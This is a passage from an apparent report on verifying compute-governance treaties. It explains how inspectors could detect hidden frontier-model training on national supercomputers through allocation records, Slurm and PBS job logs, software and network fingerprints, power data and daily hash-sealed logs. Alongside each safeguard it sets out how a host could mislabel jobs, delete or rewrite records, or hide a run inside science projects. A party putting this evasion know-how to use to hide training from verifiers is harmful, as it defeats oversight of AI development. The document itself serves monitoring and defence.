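The other kind of gap is between the computing time a project received and what it produced. OLCF tells users to acknowledge the facility in every publication with a fixed sentence that includes a contract number. A verifier can search for that number and match the papers to awards. A project that received a million node-hours and had no papers, data or software after several years would be worth asking about.

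Counting papers is a poor way to check how a project used its computing time, since some projects spend a very large amount of it on a single result. Daniel Eisenstein of Harvard has 510,000 node-hours on Aurora, largely for one simulation of the universe with 35 trillion particles. Other projects produce a database and few papers. Publication takes time, and a project whose simulations failed may have nothing worth publishing. Renewals help a little, because the fact sheets for continuing projects often describe the team's earlier work. Drummond Fielding's sheet, for example, reports a completed turbulence simulation on a grid of 10,240 cells a side.

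A better test is whether the promised output would plausibly use up the allocated hours. Randy Churchill of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory has 600,000 node-hours on Frontier to run more than a million simulations of plasma turbulence. If the award covers all of them, each simulation gets at most 0.6 node-hours, or 36 minutes on one node. A specialist could run a few to check whether that is reasonable. There should also be data to check, since the team expects to produce more than 300 petabytes.

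A lack of papers is easy to explain for paid work, because companies that pay for time as proprietary users generally don't have to publish their results. But companies also take part in the open programmes, where their projects appear in the public record. For example, GE Aerospace leads a project with a million node-hours on Frontier to simulate aircraft engines and wings, and Type One Energy leads the fusion project in the table above.

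### Lux and paid time

Checking a training run against allocation records becomes much harder when a national laboratory sells a large part of a machine's time, as with Lux. The machine opened to users in mid-November 2026 with more than 4,000 AMD MI355X GPUs. Half of its 3.5 million node-hours a year go to the Genesis Mission, and the other half are for sale. AMD, which helped pay for the machine, will use some of the paid half for development and testing and pass some on to partners. TechRadar points out that this makes the laboratory a commercial AI cloud with its chip supplier as a tenant.

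A customer has to buy at least 175,000 node-hours per six months, which OLCF says is enough to use 400 nodes for 18 days or about 40 nodes continuously for six months. Customers can run jobs on nearly the whole machine.

A Lux node is far faster than a Frontier node, so the figure can't be compared directly with Frontier's awards. OLCF lists an 8-bit peak of 5,000 trillion operations a second for each Lux GPU. If the 16-bit peak is half that, as on El Capitan's chips, a node with eight GPUs has about 13 times the 16-bit speed of a Frontier node. A verifier who compared node-hours across the two machines without converting them would badly underestimate how much computing a Lux allocation provides.

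| Time on Lux | Node-hours | Training compute at 32% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum purchase | 175,000 | 4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Run at the EU threshold | 430,000 | 10^25 FLOP |
| GPT-4-sized run | 870,000 | 2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| The whole paid half for a year | 1,750,000 | 4 × 10^25 FLOP |

A company could therefore legitimately buy half of the time for sale and train a GPT-4-sized model with it. A foreign verifier would see a national laboratory with a heavy AI load and no paper or fact sheet to explain it. Most importantly, the laboratory could show an upper limit on the training compute without revealing the customer's secrets, by sharing the node-hours and dates in its purchase records. At 55% utilisation, a customer that bought only the minimum would stay below the EU threshold, at no more than about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, unless it did most of the arithmetic in 8 bits. For larger purchases,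 the verifier would need to know what the customer ran.

### JUPITER and the Chinese centres

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, an EU body that helps pay for supercomputers, grants part of JUPITER's time, and Germany grants part through its own programmes. A verifier would have to combine both sets of awards before comparing them with the machine's capacity. Papers can supply some of the entries in this combined record. For example, the brain-image models described earlier used 315,973 accelerator-hours, about 0.15% of what JUPITER's roughly 24,000 chips could provide in a year.

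For the Chinese machines, papers on individual runs are a poor substitute for a list of allocation awards. Zhai and colleagues don't name the machine they used for their trillion-parameter test, so a foreign verifier couldn't count the run toward any centre's annual total.

The arithmetic for LineShine is the same as for Frontier. Its 22,680 nodes could provide about 199 million node-hours a year, and a run at the EU threshold would take about 18 million of them, or 9%, at 32% utilisation. If the Shenzhen centre gave a treaty partner its list of projects, the partner could look for an entry or a gap of that size. It would then have to ask the listed scientists to confirm their hours, as at Oak Ridge, but scientists who work for the same government as the centre may not be free to contradict it.

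## What job logs and system records show

Allocation records show how many node-hours a project received. The job log shows how many jobs the project ran, on how many nodes, and for how long. If a project was proposed to produce a set of climate forecasts, it should have run many separate jobs. If it instead ran one very large job that restarted every day for three months, the verifier should ask why.

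### What the scheduler records

JUPITER uses a scheduler called Slurm, and Argonne's Polaris uses one called PBS. SchedMD's *sacct* is the manual page for the command that displays Slurm's job records (SchedMD is the company that develops Slurm). It lists more than 100 fields, and these are the most useful to a verifier:

| Field | What it contains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| User and account | The login that submitted the job and the project it ran under | Doesn't prove who was using the login |
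| Job name | Any text the user chooses | Needn't describe the job |
| Nodes and node list | How many nodes the job had, and which ones | Doesn't show how hard they worked |
| Submit, start and end times | When the job joined the queue, started and stopped | Slurm resets the submit time if it puts the job back in the queue |
| State and exit code | Whether the job finished, failed, ran out of time or lost a node | A program can stop cleanly with its work half done |
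| Submit line | The full command that submitted the job | May contain little more than the name of a script |
| Container | The location of the packaged software the job ran in | Doesn't include the software itself |
| Disk reads and writes | The amount of data the job read and wrote | Depends on how the site has set up Slurm |
| Energy | The joules the job used | Accurate only if the job had its nodes to itself |

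A verifier would often learn more from the job script, which lists the commands the job ran, than from any of these fields. Slurm stores scripts only if the site has turned that option on, so a verifier should ask the site to enable it before the period to be checked.

The default settings of Slurm's `sacct` command can also mislead an inspector. An ordinary user sees only their own jobs, and a search with no dates covers only the current day. If Slurm has restarted a job under the same number, the command shows only the latest attempt unless the inspector asks for duplicates, so a run that restarted ten times could look like one short job.

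PBS keeps similar records. On Polaris, one file holds each job's user, project, times, node count and queue, and another lists the nodes PBS assigned to each job. Project and job names can be uninformative. In a sample record in OpenPBS's *Enhancing accounting logs for job lifecycle*, the project has a default name and the job name is "STDIN". A verifier would learn who submitted that job and when, but not its purpose.

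### Software records

Laboratories have looked for better ways to identify the programs running on their machines because, as *SIREN* (Jakobsche, Robertsén and colleagues, 2025) points out, users can change the names of jobs and program files at will. Python programs also run under the name of the Python interpreter. Most AI training software runs in Python, so a log entry for a large training run and one for a ten-line script could both show "python".

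SIREN attaches a small piece of code to each program as it starts. The code records the libraries the program loads and, for Python, the packages it imports. A package such as PyTorch, which researchers use to build and train neural networks, would be a strong sign of machine learning. SIREN also calculates a "fuzzy hash", a short fingerprint that changes only slightly when the program does. It scores the similarity of two fingerprints from 0 (no similarity) to 100 (effectively identical), so a laboratory can recognise a program it has seen before even if the user has renamed it or built a new version.

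Jakobsche and colleagues tested SIREN on LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland with the same type of GPU as Frontier. Over about three months, it recorded 13,448 jobs and 2.3 million processes (running programs). Only about 0.02% of the jobs had fields missing because of lost messages. But the test covered only 12 volunteers on a machine with about 200 active users a month, and SIREN misses some kinds of programs. People hiding misuse are unlikely to volunteer, so a laboratory would have to monitor all users to learn much about misuse.

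Records of the software that supercomputer jobs use have long been incomplete. Blue Waters, a former US supercomputer, used tools that recorded which software libraries each job loaded. According to *Workload Analysis of Blue Waters* (2017), these records were complete for only 51% of node-hours in 2014 and 2015 and partial for another 31%. A newer tool, introduced in late 2015, covered 4%. If a verifier finds no machine-learning libraries in records like these, the project may still have run its training during unrecorded node-hours.

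A container image, a file that packages a program with the libraries it needs, can fill some of the gaps in job logs. The log entry gives only the image's location, but an inspector who has the image can list what is inside. Later checks would be much easier if hosts kept the images of their largest jobs.

### Network records

Network switches can record which nodes exchanged data, when, and how much. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) used such records to study language-model training on a commercial platform whose customers didn't disclose how they had set up their jobs.

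The method first groups GPUs into jobs. If GPU A sends data to GPU B, and B sends data to C, it puts all three in the same job. GPUs inside one server can also communicate without using the switches, so the method merges groups that occupy exactly the same set of servers.

The method then looks for the repeating pattern of training steps. At the end of each step, copies of the model exchange adjustments in large transfers of varying sizes. Each group of layers passes results to the next in smaller transfers of a constant size. The gaps between transfers are much longer between steps than within a step, so the method can find where each step ends.

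Jiang and colleagues report that one minute of network data was enough to identify every training job and how it divided its work. The reconstructed timelines were within 0.3% of the true ones. A step count would greatly help a verifier, because training compute is the number of steps multiplied by the compute per step.

The method got its perfect score on a platform for training language models. Its grouping step would work equally well on a simulation, whose nodes also exchange data constantly, so the score doesn't show that the method can separate training from science. The pattern of transfers might distinguish the two, but somebody would have to test that on a machine that runs both.

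### What a long training run leaves behind

Laboratories limit how long a job can run so that other users get a turn. On Polaris the limit is 3 hours for jobs on 10 to 24 nodes, 6 hours for 25 to 99 nodes and 24 hours for anything larger. A 90-day training run there would have to be split into at least 90 jobs.

Each of these jobs starts by loading the checkpoint that the previous one saved. In the log, they appear as a chain of jobs from the same user on the same number of nodes, each starting soon after the last one stopped. The node count tends to stay the same because developers normally divide the model among GPUs in the same way throughout a run. Many of the jobs will end in the state "TIMEOUT" because they reached the time limit, and some will end in "NODE_FAIL" because a node broke. A program that tracks its remaining time can save a checkpoint and stop just before the limit, in which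 case Slurm records the job as completed.

The file records should show a checkpoint at regular intervals, nearly always of the same size. The checkpoint holds a precise copy of the parameters and one or more running averages, each of which takes about four bytes per parameter. For a 70-billion-parameter model, that is about 560 gigabytes with one running average, or 840 with two, which is common.

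Training a language model also reads data steadily, but at a low rate. The 15 trillion tokens used to train the larger Apertus model would take up about 60 terabytes at four bytes each. Reading them over 90 days would require less than 8 megabytes a second, which an ordinary laptop disk could supply.

Image models read much more data. A standard run in the JUPITER brain-tissue study used about 150 million image patches of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels, counting repeats. At one byte per pixel, that is about 630 terabytes, ten times the Apertus text, though the run did only about 1/6,000 as much computing. The program could have kept repeated patches in memory, which would reduce the reading. A verifier who looks only for heavy reading would therefore find the brain study and miss the language model.

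### The JUPITER jobs

*Samples, Sources, Space* describes the brain-tissue study's jobs in detail. The 315,973 accelerator-hours went to 93 training runs, each producing its own model. The team used 16 nodes for the smallest models, 32 for the medium ones and 64 for the largest, with four accelerators per node. Every job ran under Slurm from the same container image, and the training software was PyTorch.

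The average run used about 3,400 accelerator-hours, which is 53 hours on 16 nodes or 13 hours on 64. With a 24-hour job limit like the one on Polaris, the log would show many short chains of one to three jobs. Training a language model with the same total hours would more likely leave one long chain. An allocation record would show the same number of hours in both cases.

The team also ran 124 smaller jobs to test the finished models. These took 32,751 accelerator-hours in total, or about four hours each on 16 nodes. The smallest training runs also used 16 nodes, so a verifier would have to tell the two apart by how long they ran.

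The paper's published total leaves out abandoned training attempts, data loading and prediction jobs, so the job log should show more hours. A verifier should ask the team to identify the extra jobs. A log with fewer hours than the paper would be much harder to explain.

### Climate ensembles and turbulence simulations

In a climate ensemble, researchers run the same model many times from slightly different starting points to see how far the results spread. The runs, called members, don't depend on one another, so a log would typically show dozens of similar jobs running side by side, each on a small part of the machine. Slurm lets users submit such a set as a job array, and the jobs can then be matched by their job numbers.

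A large turbulence simulation looks much more like training. According to *Learning the Entropic Relaxation* (Lara Benitez, Hegazy and colleagues, 2026), a full simulation has to resolve the smallest eddies, and the number of values it tracks in three dimensions grows with the Reynolds number (a measure of how turbulent a flow is) to the power 9/4. A Reynolds number ten times higher requires about 180 times as many values. Researchers therefore use as many nodes as they can get, and a simulation that takes weeks must run as a chain of equal-sized jobs that restart from saved states.

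| Record | Language-model training | Climate ensemble | Turbulence simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | One long chain, same node count | Many similar jobs at once | One long chain, same node count |
| Reading | Slow and steady, from one data set | Mostly at the start of each job | Mostly the last saved state |
| Writing | Checkpoints of equal size | Climate data for later study | Very large snapshots |
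| Software | Python and a machine-learning package | Climate model code | Fluid dynamics code |

These patterns are typical, but some projects won't fit them. The software row is the most useful for separating turbulence simulations from training. Tang and colleagues note that fluid dynamics codes are usually written in languages such as C and Fortran, while AI programs are typically in Python. File sizes help too. An INCITE project completed a turbulence simulation with 10,240 cells a side, or about 1.07 trillion cells in total. If a snapshot stores five 64-bit numbers for each cell (density, pressure and three for velocity), it takes up 43 terabytes, about 77 times as much as the 560-gigabyte checkpoint.

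### Rebuilding a 90-day run

The log below is invented. The machine has the same nodes as Frontier, and the host lets this project run jobs for up to ten days. All the jobs belong to one user on a project declared as a climate ensemble.

| Job | Name | Nodes | Start | End | Hours | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ens_main | 2,400 | 1 March, 00:00 | 11 March, 00:00 | 240 | TIMEOUT |
| 2 | ens_main | 2,400 | 11 March, 02:00 | 17 March, 20:00 | 162 | NODE_FAIL |
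| 3 | ens_main | 2,400 | 17 March, 23:00 | 27 March, 23:00 | 240 | TIMEOUT |
| 4 | ens_main | 2,400 | 28 March, 01:00 | 7 April, 01:00 | 240 | TIMEOUT |
| 5 | ens_main | 2,400 | 7 April, 03:00 | 17 April, 03:00 | 240 | TIMEOUT |
| 6 | ens_test | 64 | 12 April, 09:00 | 12 April, 15:00 | 6 | COMPLETED |
| 7 | ens_main | 2,400 | 17 April, 05:00 | 27 April, 05:00 | 240 | TIMEOUT |
| 8 | ens_main | 2,400 | 27 April, 07:00 | 7 May, 07:00 | 240 | TIMEOUT |
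| 9 | ens_main | 2,400 | 7 May, 09:00 | 17 May, 09:00 | 240 | TIMEOUT |
| 10 | ens_main | 2,400 | 17 May, 11:00 | 27 May, 11:00 | 240 | TIMEOUT |
| 11 | ens_main | 2,400 | 27 May, 13:00 | 30 May, 00:00 | 59 | COMPLETED |

Ten of the eleven jobs form a chain. They use the same number of nodes, and each starts two or three hours after the last one ended. Job 6 ran at the same time as job 5 on far fewer nodes, so it was probably a test and doesn't belong in the total. The ten jobs ran for 2,141 hours:

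2,141 hours × 2,400 nodes = 5.14 million node-hours

This is nearly four times the largest INCITE award on Frontier for 2026, so an ordinary user could not have done it without the host's help. It also doesn't look like an ensemble, whose members would be separate smaller jobs. But the verifier should check the job steps, the separate programs launched inside each job. If job 1 contained 24 steps on 100 nodes each, it could have been an ensemble, or it could have trained 24 smaller AI models. For the rest of the example, each job contains one step that uses all 2,400 nodes.

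To estimate the training compute, the verifier assumes that the chain was a training run. Each node has four chips with a 16-bit peak of 383 trillion operations a second:

5.14 million node-hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 383 × 10^12 = 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP at peak

2.8 × 10^25 × 0.32 = 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP at 32% utilisation

The estimate is just below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and the run would have crossed it if utilisation was above 35%. Dash and colleagues measured 38% on Frontier with a smaller model, so the verifier can't tell from the log alone whether the run crossed the threshold.

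The storage records offer another way to estimate it. Suppose they show that the chain wrote 560 gigabytes every three hours and read 72 terabytes of data over the 90 days. At eight bytes per parameter, the model has 70 billion parameters. At four bytes per token, it read 18 trillion tokens. The usual formula then gives:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) = 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP

This doesn't depend on utilisation at all, but it has uncertainties of its own. The next table shows how much the assumptions matter.

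| Method | Assumption | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Node-hours | 22% utilisation | 6.2 × 10^24 |
| Node-hours | 32% utilisation | 9.1 × 10^24 |
| Node-hours | 55% utilisation | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| File sizes | 8 bytes per parameter, 4 per token | 7.6 × 10^24 |
| File sizes | 12 bytes per parameter, 4 per token | 5.0 × 10^24 |
| File sizes | 8 bytes per parameter, 2 per token | 1.5 × 10^25 |
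| Upper limit | Chips at their 16-bit peak the whole time | 2.8 × 10^25 |

Most of the estimates fall between 5 × 10^24 and 10^25. The high value from file sizes is less likely than the others because it would require 53% utilisation, which nobody has published for Frontier's chips. The verifier could settle this by asking how many bytes the data set uses per token, since two bytes can distinguish only 65,536 tokens and some language models have larger vocabularies.

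Interrupted jobs add very little uncertainty. When a job stops without warning, the program loses any work done since the last checkpoint. With a checkpoint every three hours and nine interruptions, it could have lost at most 27 hours, or 1.3% of the total.

The upper limit is the firmest result. If the log is complete, these jobs could not have reached the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California and New York, even at the chips' full 16-bit speed and whether or not the chain was a training run. The log isn't enough to tell whether it was one, since a large turbulence simulation could have produced the same eleven lines. To determine that, the verifier needs the software records, the container image or the checkpoints.

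### Users who misuse a machine

Laboratories already deal with users who run something other than what they said they would. Jakobsche and colleagues cite a series of cyberattacks and reports of cryptocurrency mining on supercomputers as reasons for closer monitoring, and they say better software records could reveal when users deviate from an allocation's purpose. The nearest precedent for a hidden training run is from 2014, when researchers mined cryptocurrency on a National Science Foundation machine.

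A large training run is more likely than cryptocurrency mining to stand out in the job log, because it needs many nodes working together for weeks, while miners can split their work into small jobs that hardly communicate. If an intruder used a stolen password, the log would show the name of an innocent user, and the laboratory would have to ask that user whether the jobs were theirs.

Routine monitoring is usually meant to find faulty or inefficient jobs, not misuse. *Energy-aware operation of HPC systems in Germany* (2024) describes how centres try to identify which application a job is running, and how some automatically notify users about faulty jobs. Many centres still look for faulty jobs by hand. The Jülich centre, which runs JUPITER, gives users detailed reports on their own jobs. These systems are good at finding jobs that waste computing resources, but a well-tuned training run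 wastes very little, so it would not stand out unless someone also checked whether it matched the project.

### Who controls the log

A user can choose misleading names but can't normally edit the scheduler's records. The host can, because it runs the scheduler and the database.

SchedMD's *Accounting and Resource Limits* shows that job records depend heavily on the site's choices. A site can write job records to a text file or a database, or set Slurm to store no job information. It can also delete old records automatically, for example after 12 months. Slurm can archive them before deleting them, but SchedMD says this option is off by default. Administrators can change some fields after a job has finished, including its comment and one of its exit codes.

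Missing records can have innocent causes. If Slurm's database is down for long enough, the queue of records waiting to be sent to it fills up and Slurm starts dropping them. PBS has gaps by design, because its log leaves out changes the scheduler itself makes to a job, according to OpenPBS. A verifier who finds a gap should ask for the database's error messages from that period and check whether they match the gap.

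### Records that have to agree

A false log is difficult to maintain because other records cover the same jobs. If the host deleted the ten large jobs from the example log, a quarter of the machine would appear to have been idle for 90 days. A quarter of the gap between Frontier's idle power and its Linpack power is about 3.5 MW, so the electricity meter would record roughly 7,600 MWh more than the logged jobs could account for. That would be hard to pass off as normal variation on a machine like Frontier.

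If the host kept the training jobs in the logs but assigned them to real science projects, the electricity total would match the logs. But the projects' scientists would have to confirm hours they never used, the storage system would have to contain simulation results of the right size and date, and the software records would have to show simulation codes.

The independence of records matters more to a verifier than their number. Polaris sends its job records and GPU readings to a storage system outside the supercomputer, which protects them if the machine fails or a user breaks into it. But Argonne runs both systems, so a foreign verifier would still have to trust Argonne. An electricity company's meter, a chip supplier's repair records and scientists at foreign universities are better sources because the host doesn't control them. Repair records could be particularly useful for checking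 a log that declares long idle periods, since failures from heavy use would be unexpected in an idle machine.

### Sealing the log early

The host can also make its log harder to rewrite unnoticed by running each day's records through a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns any file into a short code. Unlike a fuzzy hash, a cryptographic hash changes completely if even one character of the file changes. The host would send the verifier each day's code and keep the log.

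The code reveals nothing useful about the jobs, so a host with secret work might accept the arrangement. If a dispute arose months later, the host would show the logs for the days in question and the verifier would recalculate their codes. If even one start time had changed, the codes would no longer match. Each day's file could also include the previous day's code, so the host couldn't replace or remove one day without changing every later code.

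A host that hasn't sealed its logs can wait to falsify them until it knows what the verifier has found. If the verifier asked about a high electricity bill in April, the host could then write an April log that explains it. With daily sealing, the host would have to invent any false entries the same day, before it knew which power readings, papers or witnesses they would have to match.

A full copy of the log would be stronger still, because the verifier could search it for chains of jobs without relying on the host to choose what to show. Open centres could provide one after replacing users' names with codes. Slurm can also collect the records of several machines in one database, so a funding agency could hold the records for all the centres it funds. That would help against a dishonest laboratory but not against a government that controls both the laboratory and the agency.

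Sealing can't correct an entry that was false when the scheduler wrote it. If the invented project's jobs were called "ens_main" on 1 March, the sealed log would preserve that name. Sealing also doesn't help if the host deletes the log, so a verifier should agree with the host in advance on how long it must keep the records, job scripts and container images. A year is too short if inspections happen every two years.

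## Telling scientific AI from general-purpose training

Records of PyTorch and a long chain of equal-sized jobs would contradict the declaration of a project declared as a climate ensemble, but they would fit one declared as an AI climate model. Researchers now openly train models of weather, materials, molecules and engineering systems on national supercomputers, so an honest host's job log also contains training runs. The verifier therefore has to work out what kind of model a training run produced.

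Some jobs combine simulation and training. In a drug-discovery project on LineShine, an AI model proposes molecules, slower physical simulations check some of them, and the results correct the model as the job runs. Dongarra reports that the team screened 10 trillion candidate compounds this way in 22.6 hours on 20,480 nodes, about 90% of the machine. Asking whether that job was simulation or AI would not help a verifier, because it was both.

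### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the programme for the Department of Energy, says people overlook that it is "AI for something", according to FedScoop's *Energy Department sets up $293M funding opportunity for Genesis Mission teams*. MeriTalk (2026) reports that the department set 26 scientific challenges and received more than 5,000 proposals. Its first-year portfolio has 297 projects.

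Of the first 278 projects, universities lead 168, federal laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE funds 12 Genesis Mission Phase II projects with $159M* (2026). So for most projects, a verifier could question a lead investigator who doesn't work for the host.

Many of the projects train models. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists 12 larger awards, including one to the University of California San Diego to expand a database of RNA structures fivefold and train models on it. Under another, Oak Ridge will use chemical language models to propose molecules that bind rare-earth metals. The department now calls nearly all of this work "Super Intelligence", so a verifier can't infer a model's size or purpose from the label.

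AI companies supply much of the computing and many of the models for the Genesis Mission. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that 11 partners have committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. NVIDIA promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google are also contributing. Project teams reach commercial models through a shared gateway, according to FedScoop. Reflection AI, which publishes its models' parameters (weights), will provide models to the national laboratories, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026).

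The list of partners also changes, so a verifier who wants to know which companies had access to a project needs dates as well as names. Anthropic was among the first companies to join, but by March 2026 it had disappeared from the list after a dispute with the Department of Defense. By October it was contributing again.

Computing credits usually pay for time in a company's own data centre. A Genesis project could therefore train its model at a commercial site, and the run would not appear in a laboratory's job log. To count the programme's training runs, a verifier would have to ask the projects as well as the laboratories.

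### Lux and the Argonne centre

AMD has named three Genesis projects with time on Lux, the new AI machine at Oak Ridge. According to TechRadar, one uses AI agents to help design fusion power plants, and another forecasts river flow and temperature weeks to years ahead for power stations in the Tennessee Valley. The third is a "foundation model factory" that produces custom models for materials and manufacturing tasks such as designing 3D-printed alloys.

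The model factory is the hardest of the three to check because its declared purpose is to train many models, so a log full of training jobs of every size would be consistent with it. The verifier would need a list of the models, with the size and training data of each, to find any discrepancy in the log. AMD, a part-funder and tenant of the machine, also supplied its processors and software.

Argonne's planned centre, for which NVIDIA would supply the GPUs, would depend even more on private money. The laboratory says that 100,000 GPUs would make the centre the world's largest AI computing resource dedicated to science, engineering and medicine. Smith reports that Argonne expects the first phase to need at least $6 billion in private financing over 18 months. The laboratory also asked how a consortium of universities and medical centres might share the machine, and invited proposals from organisations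 that want to use it, help fund it or reserve part of it.

Argonne hasn't settled what its investors will get in return, but those who put in $6 billion will presumably want something, and reserved computing capacity is the obvious thing to offer. The site could then run cancer research and a company's private training in the same building. A treaty partner should ask for the reservation contracts, since a declaration of "science, engineering and medicine" might describe only part of the workload.

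### Training a model of the forces between atoms

An interatomic potential is a model that predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the forces between them from their positions. Chemists can calculate these from quantum mechanics, but slowly. The model that Zhou and colleagues trained on LineShine and CNIS, the second Chinese exascale machine, is about 100 times faster than the usual quantum method.

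The training data consist of 473 million arrangements of atoms, including crystals, molecules and catalyst surfaces, with energies and forces from quantum calculations. The program links each atom to its neighbours, with an average of 7,610 links per arrangement and about 3.6 trillion in total. Zhou and colleagues treat the links as the counterpart of a language model's tokens, because processing them takes most of the computing.

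The model first predicts the energy, E. The force on an atom is how quickly the energy falls as the atom moves:

F = −∂E/∂X

Here X is the atom's position. The program calculates the forces by working backwards through the model. It compares them with the quantum results, then works backwards through the force calculation to find out how to adjust the parameters. Each iteration takes four passes through the model, while a language model needs two, one forward and one backward. According to Zhou and colleagues, this doubles the computing and memory required.

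The training used FP32 because lower-precision numbers would make the forces too inaccurate for stable simulations. Each accelerator in CNIS has a peak of 65.5 trillion operations a second in FP32 and 470 trillion in FP16, so a verifier who worked from node-hours and assumed 16-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation would overestimate the training compute about sevenfold.

The model comes in three sizes, with 1.09 billion, 2.47 billion and 11.5 billion parameters. All are mixture-of-experts models, and the largest uses 2.89 billion parameters at a time. Zhou and colleagues fully trained only the smallest, which matched or came close to the best existing models on most of their tests. They used the other two for speed tests on both machines, at up to full scale.

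The largest version performed 2.97 × 10^21 FLOP in 1,000 iterations on CNIS, which took about 47 minutes. Zhou and colleagues say those iterations covered 30 million samples, so one pass through the data would take:

(473 million ÷ 30 million) × 2.97 × 10^21 ≈ 4.7 × 10^22 FLOP

But they also give a maximum batch of about 4,000 arrangements on CNIS, which would make only 4 million in 1,000 iterations and raise the total to 3.5 × 10^23. At the lower figure, one pass would take about 12 hours on CNIS instead of four days, which fits better with their claim that training takes hours. At either figure, a single pass is less than 4% of the EU threshold.

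In other respects the model looks a lot like a language model. It runs in PyTorch and uses experts and self-attention, the mechanism language models use to relate each word to the others. An earlier version had a more efficient kind of attention, but Zhou and colleagues replaced it with the standard kind, partly because the standard kind suits the chips' matrix units better. A verifier who saw only the list of software packages, or a rough description of the model's layers, could easily mistake it for a language model.

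### Two hard cases

Scientific language models are harder to classify than models that take atoms as input and predict forces, which are easy to classify once the verifier can see their data. In August 2026 the Department of Energy announced Genesis-Science-1, a language model meant to carry out scientific computing work from plan to report. According to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026), the company will obtain the computing power, train the model from scratch and publish the weights. Scientists at the national laboratories will supply data and test the results. The model's training will include reconstructed research projects, with old Fortran code and failed runs.

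The other hard case is a scientific model that starts from a general one, such as Daniel Jacobson's biological version of Llama 4 on Frontier. Most of that model's training happened elsewhere, before the project began.

### Training compute

Two open language models show how much computing general-purpose training takes. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 23 billion active parameters, training on 18 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, the full run will take 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Arcee trained its earlier general model, Trinity Large, for 33 days on 2,048 NVIDIA B300 GPUs, according to The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*. If each GPU equals 2.5 H100s and utilisation was 32%, that run took about 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

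| Model | Training data | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest interatomic potential, one pass | Atoms | 4.7 × 10^22 to 3.5 × 10^23 |
| Brain-image models on JUPITER, 93 runs | Images | 9.4 × 10^22 |
| Lucie 7B | Text | 10^23 |
| Marin 535B | Text and code | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| Trinity Large | Text | 4.7 × 10^24 (estimate) |
| Apertus 70B | Text | 6.3 × 10^24 |

The scientific models in the table are smaller than the large language models, but they overlap with Lucie. Scientific models could also use more compute than those in the table. Basecamp Research, a biology company, trained its models on more than 10 trillion tokens of DNA, according to R&D World's *Basecamp partners with Anthropic, NVIDIA for genomic database*. A DNA model with 40 billion parameters that read 10 trillion tokens once would need 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about as much as Marin. A large run is therefore a reason for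 a verifier to look more closely, but not proof that the model is general-purpose.

Cost gives a rough idea of which Genesis projects are worth checking. Trinity cost about $20 million. At the same cost per FLOP, a small Genesis team that spent the maximum award of $750,000 entirely on computing would get about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. But teams also receive computing time and credits, and the size of those grants is a better guide than the dollar figures.

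When a team fine-tunes a model, the laboratory's records leave out the compute used for the original training. California's definition counts both, so a verifier applying it would need the base model's figure from its developer. At the laboratory, the verifier would need to check whether the team really started from an existing model. Jacobson's 750,000 node-hours could supply about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP at 32% utilisation, half of Marin's total. A single fine-tuning run normally takes far less than that, although a project may run many experiments.

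The training log, if it is genuine, can help show whether a run started from a new model or an already trained one. A new language model assigns nearly equal probability to every token in its vocabulary, so its first recorded error is close to the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size, or about 11.5 for 100,000 tokens. A model already trained on the language typically starts at 2 or 3 on ordinary text. The verifier can also compare the first checkpoint with the published weights of the general model.

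### Data and architecture

The amount of training data is a poor way to tell scientific AI from general-purpose training. Basecamp's 10 trillion DNA tokens and the 3.6 trillion links between atoms are in the same range as the training data of the general-purpose models Lucie (2.3 trillion tokens) and Apertus (15 trillion).

An inspector can learn much more from a sample of the training data than from its volume. DNA has four letters, so if each letter is a token, a DNA file contains only a handful of different tokens, while a text file for a language model contains tens of thousands. Chemical language models fall in between, because they usually read molecules written as strings of characters. An inspector told only that the data were "tokenised" could not distinguish these cases, but a chemist who saw a sample could easily tell molecule strings from English.

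A sample of the training data is less conclusive for models trained on scientific text and for fine-tuned models. Genesis-Science-1 will learn from papers, code and documentation, which are ordinary text on scientific subjects. Developers of general-purpose models want the same material, and Marin's data include scientific text and code. If a model is fine-tuned, even a purely scientific sample proves little, because the model may keep most of what it learned before the project started.

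Architecture is most useful as a test at the model's input and output. A language model starts with a table with one row for each token in its vocabulary and ends by giving every token a score. An interatomic potential takes in atoms and the distances between them and outputs an energy. The host could show the verifier the names and dimensions of the layers without revealing any weights, and this would normally be enough to tell the two apart. It wouldn't distinguish a scientific language model from a general one, since fine-tuning doesn't change the architecture.

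A verifier should probably count a scientific language model as general-purpose unless the host can show otherwise. A model that can read papers, write Fortran and plan experiments can do a great deal outside science, whatever its developers intended. This rule would also cover honest research, but it would only require the host to add a line to a declaration, while an exemption for "scientific" language models would invite hosts to claim it for every undeclared run.

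### Published outputs and the weights

A published model lets the verifier check the declared training compute. The verifier can find the number of active parameters and training tokens from the weights and a technical report, apply the formula, and compare the result with the node-hours in the job log. If the log shows five times as much computing as the model needed, the team should explain what the rest was for.

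Abandoned runs and speed tests are common innocent reasons for a job to have no matching model. The tests of the two larger interatomic potentials, for example, left no finished model. A short speed test is easy to recognise, however, because it might take a few hours of a machine's time, while a run at the EU threshold takes weeks.

Marin's developers stream the training log publicly during the run instead of only publishing it afterwards, and they predicted the model's score on a standard benchmark before the run finished. If a national laboratory did the same for its largest declared runs, outsiders could compare the step count with the machine's power draw each day. That would make it much harder to invent a log afterwards that fits those readings.

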